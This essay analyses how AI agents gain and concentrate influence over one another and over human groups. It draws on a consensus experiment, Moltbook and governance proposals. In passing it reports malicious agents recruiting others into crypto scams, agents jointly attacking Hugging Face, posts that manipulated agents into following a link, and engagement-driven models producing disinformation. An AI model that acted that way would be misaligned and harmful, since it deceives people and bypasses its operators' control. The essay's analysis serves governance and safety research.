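Power among agents matters most if it affects people. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that agents can change what people do in a group. Chen, Liu and colleagues put people and agents in groups of 24 to describe an ambiguous shape made of geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the program paired members at random. Both partners wrote a sentence about the shape, then saw each other's sentence. They earned more money the more similar their sentences were. Participants knew that some partners might be AI but not which ones.

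The researchers varied the number of agents and measured how similar the group's descriptions were in the last round:

| Agents in the group of 24 | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.73 |

A few agents seemed to help people agree, while larger minorities of agents disrupted agreement. With 18 agents the group agreed again, but on descriptions with words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical", where the group with 3 agents had settled on words like "rabbit" and "sit". In all the groups with 8 or more agents, the people moved toward the agents' way of describing the shape more than the agents moved toward the people's. People in the group with 18 agents also agreed less with the final description than those in the group with 3.

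Chen and colleagues report that when agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 60.7% of the final vocabulary. This figure is adjusted for group size, so 50% would mean that agents and people contributed equally per head. For a single word, a score of 60.7% would mean that agents accounted for about 44% of its early uses, with each agent using it about 1.5 times as often as each person. That is a real advantage, but much smaller than it would be if 60.7% were the agents' unadjusted share.

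Judging by the numbers of participants, each row of the table represents only one group. The statistical tests treat the group's members as independent observations, although they had influenced one another for 40 rounds. Another group with eight agents might have behaved quite differently, so the thresholds are uncertain. The finding that people can adopt agents' conventions is more secure than the claim that this happens once agents make up a particular share of the group.

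Influence was spread widely among the agents in these groups, with no single agent leading, but it was concentrated in the one model they all ran on. Before anyone had interacted, the agents' descriptions were already much more alike than people's, and the agents changed their wording less over time than people did. When eight agents ran on a smaller model instead, similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73 and the agents had less influence on the concepts that people used.

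Chen and colleagues also did not test whether one agent could give other agents a convention that those agents then passed on to people. The agents in the experiment got their shared habits from training.

An agent's influence over other agents can affect people more directly when those agents have resources and tools. If an agent has a payment card or access to its operator's files, another agent can affect people by persuading it to use them. *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that malicious agents have recruited others into cryptocurrency scams. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents working together can harm an outside company, though it is unclear whether the attack needed an individual coordinator.

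An agent might also gain power by influencing decisions that people delegate to other agents. Suppose an agent publishes a review that raises the share of purchasing agents recommending a supplier by 3 percentage points, and operators accept 80% of the recommendations. If 10,000 purchasing agents each handle one \$500 order, the review moves 240 orders worth \$120,000 to that supplier, even if no person has read it. Kulveit and colleagues note that companies already delegate some choices about trading, logistics and product recommendations to automated systems. But the idea that one agent could steer many such decisions by leading a community of agents is still a conjecture.

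An agent could also influence later models through their training data. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their accounts entered the data used to train later models, and models from other companies can now imitate it after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread mostly through what people wrote, and a model that can imitate it on request doesn't necessarily behave like it otherwise.

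| Link | Shown or conjectured |
|---|---|
| One agent changes what another does | Shown in experiments with pairs of agents |
| Many agents on one model change a human group's convention | Shown in one game, with one group for each number of agents |
| Agents acting together harm outsiders | Shown by the attack on Hugging Face |
| One agent's lead among agents gives it influence over people | Conjectured |
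| AI systems together displace human control | Conjectured from arguments about incentives |

### Is an early hierarchy a warning sign?

PropensityLabs treated the popularity of power-seeking posts on Moltbook as a warning. The opposing view is that attention gives an agent no power in a community where agents rarely change one another. According to De Mooy, Jing Wang holds a similar view. Wang finds "profound individual inertia" among Moltbook's agents and thinks that their prompts and models determine what they do. If Wang is right, the site's most popular accounts have little influence on how other agents behave, even though they have audiences.

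The tests for influence on Moltbook mostly support this, but attention could still give some power to whoever controls a popular account. For example, an attacker who took over such an account could use it to spread posts like those Zenity Labs used to get other people's agents to follow a link.

De Mooy accepts Wang's findings but argues that interactions between agents can still cause harm. She cites a Stanford study in which AI models that competed for engagement produced much more disinformation, even when instructed to be truthful. This is a reason to worry about how platforms reward agents rather than about the leading agents in particular, because replacing those agents would leave the same rewards in place.

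She also expects the inertia to fade, because OpenAI has hired OpenClaw's creator and plans to build personal agents with lasting memory. It may, but many agents on Moltbook already ran on OpenClaw and kept memory files, so memory alone did not produce strong mutual influence. More capable models or a shared task might matter more. The agents on the July message board had a common goal and readily took on one another's assignments.

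For this reason, the July board is a more serious warning than Moltbook's upvotes. A researcher could test whether attention develops into authority over other agents' work by picking the most upvoted accounts on a site and a set of equally active but less popular ones. Six months later, accounts in both sets would send other agents the same harmless requests. If agents complied equally often with both, early popularity would not have been a sign of later authority.

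### When concentrated influence helps

Concentrated influence can make a group better at its work, for example when a coordinator prevents duplicated effort or when the prominent agents are reliable, as in some of Zhang and Krishnamurthy's simulated networks.

Giving influence to the right agent is difficult. Bause and colleagues found that an agent's confidence predicted its influence better than its competence did. Suppose the best of five agents would lead the group to success 80% of the time, and each of the others 65% of the time. If the group chose leaders by confidence and picked the best agent only 40% of the time, it would succeed 71% of the time. If the agents took turns leading, it would succeed 68% of the time, so when a group is this bad at recognizing competence, rotation lowers its success rate by only 3 percentage points.

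Competence also doesn't rule out a coup. An operator whose 60 agents give the best advice might deserve the influence they give her, but she could later use it for something else. The better their advice has been, the less closely others may check it.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Rotating roles would stop one agent from keeping a position indefinitely. The main drawback is lost knowledge, since a coordinator that has followed every project for a day can assign work better than a newcomer. Good notes would reduce this loss, and on the July board one agent handed its findings to a successor. Elections may not produce much rotation, given how often incumbents won in Seyedin and colleagues' games. Rotation also leaves the concentration by operator or developer unchanged if the next agent has the same operator or runs on the same model.

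Using models from several developers addresses that problem. Hammond and colleagues warn that systems with shared components may fail together, and De Mooy wants developers to show that their training sources, evaluators and alignment strategies are diverse. To reduce the risk of a coup, Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties. If four models from different developers had equal influence, the Herfindahl index by developer would be 0.25, compared with 0.68 in the earlier example.

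But equal numbers of agents don't guarantee equal influence, because a stronger model may prevail over weaker ones, as in Minegishi and colleagues' naming games. The models may also be less independent than they seem. De Mooy points out that open models trained on GPT-4's outputs often adopt its phrasing and caution, so four developers' models could share one developer's habits. She proposes that developers disclose which models' outputs they trained on, which would at least make the shared source visible.

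The rule that made agents merge their competing claims has the most direct experimental support. Venkatesh and Cui compared groups with and without it and found that it improved performance and somewhat reduced concentration. However, it works within a group whose designer controls the software, and it would not limit the power of an operator who runs most of the agents.

For an open platform, disclosing who operates each agent is more useful, because outsiders can't otherwise calculate concentration by operator. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving agents IDs to support monitoring and trust. They also favor common technical standards that prevent lock-in, since a dominant platform is easier to displace if users can move elsewhere. They expect companies to build some of this infrastructure on their own, but too little of what is needed for monitoring and incident reporting.

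The closest evidence on how people respond to disclosure is indirect. In Chen and colleagues' study, people were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. Chen and colleagues conclude that hiding which participants are AI removes a form of protection. But participants weren't told who was AI. They guessed after the game, so some may have attributed a description to AI because they disliked it. The preference was reversed in the group with 18 agents, though that group had only six people. A better test would label the AI partners in a random half of the groups and compare the conventions each half adopted.

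That experiment would still test whether people react to learning that a partner is an AI. Disclosing operators would instead tell people, or their agents, which accounts belong together. An agent that had read the same recommendation from 60 accounts run by one person could then count it as one opinion. The platform could do this without publishing anyone's name by giving all of an operator's accounts the same anonymous label.
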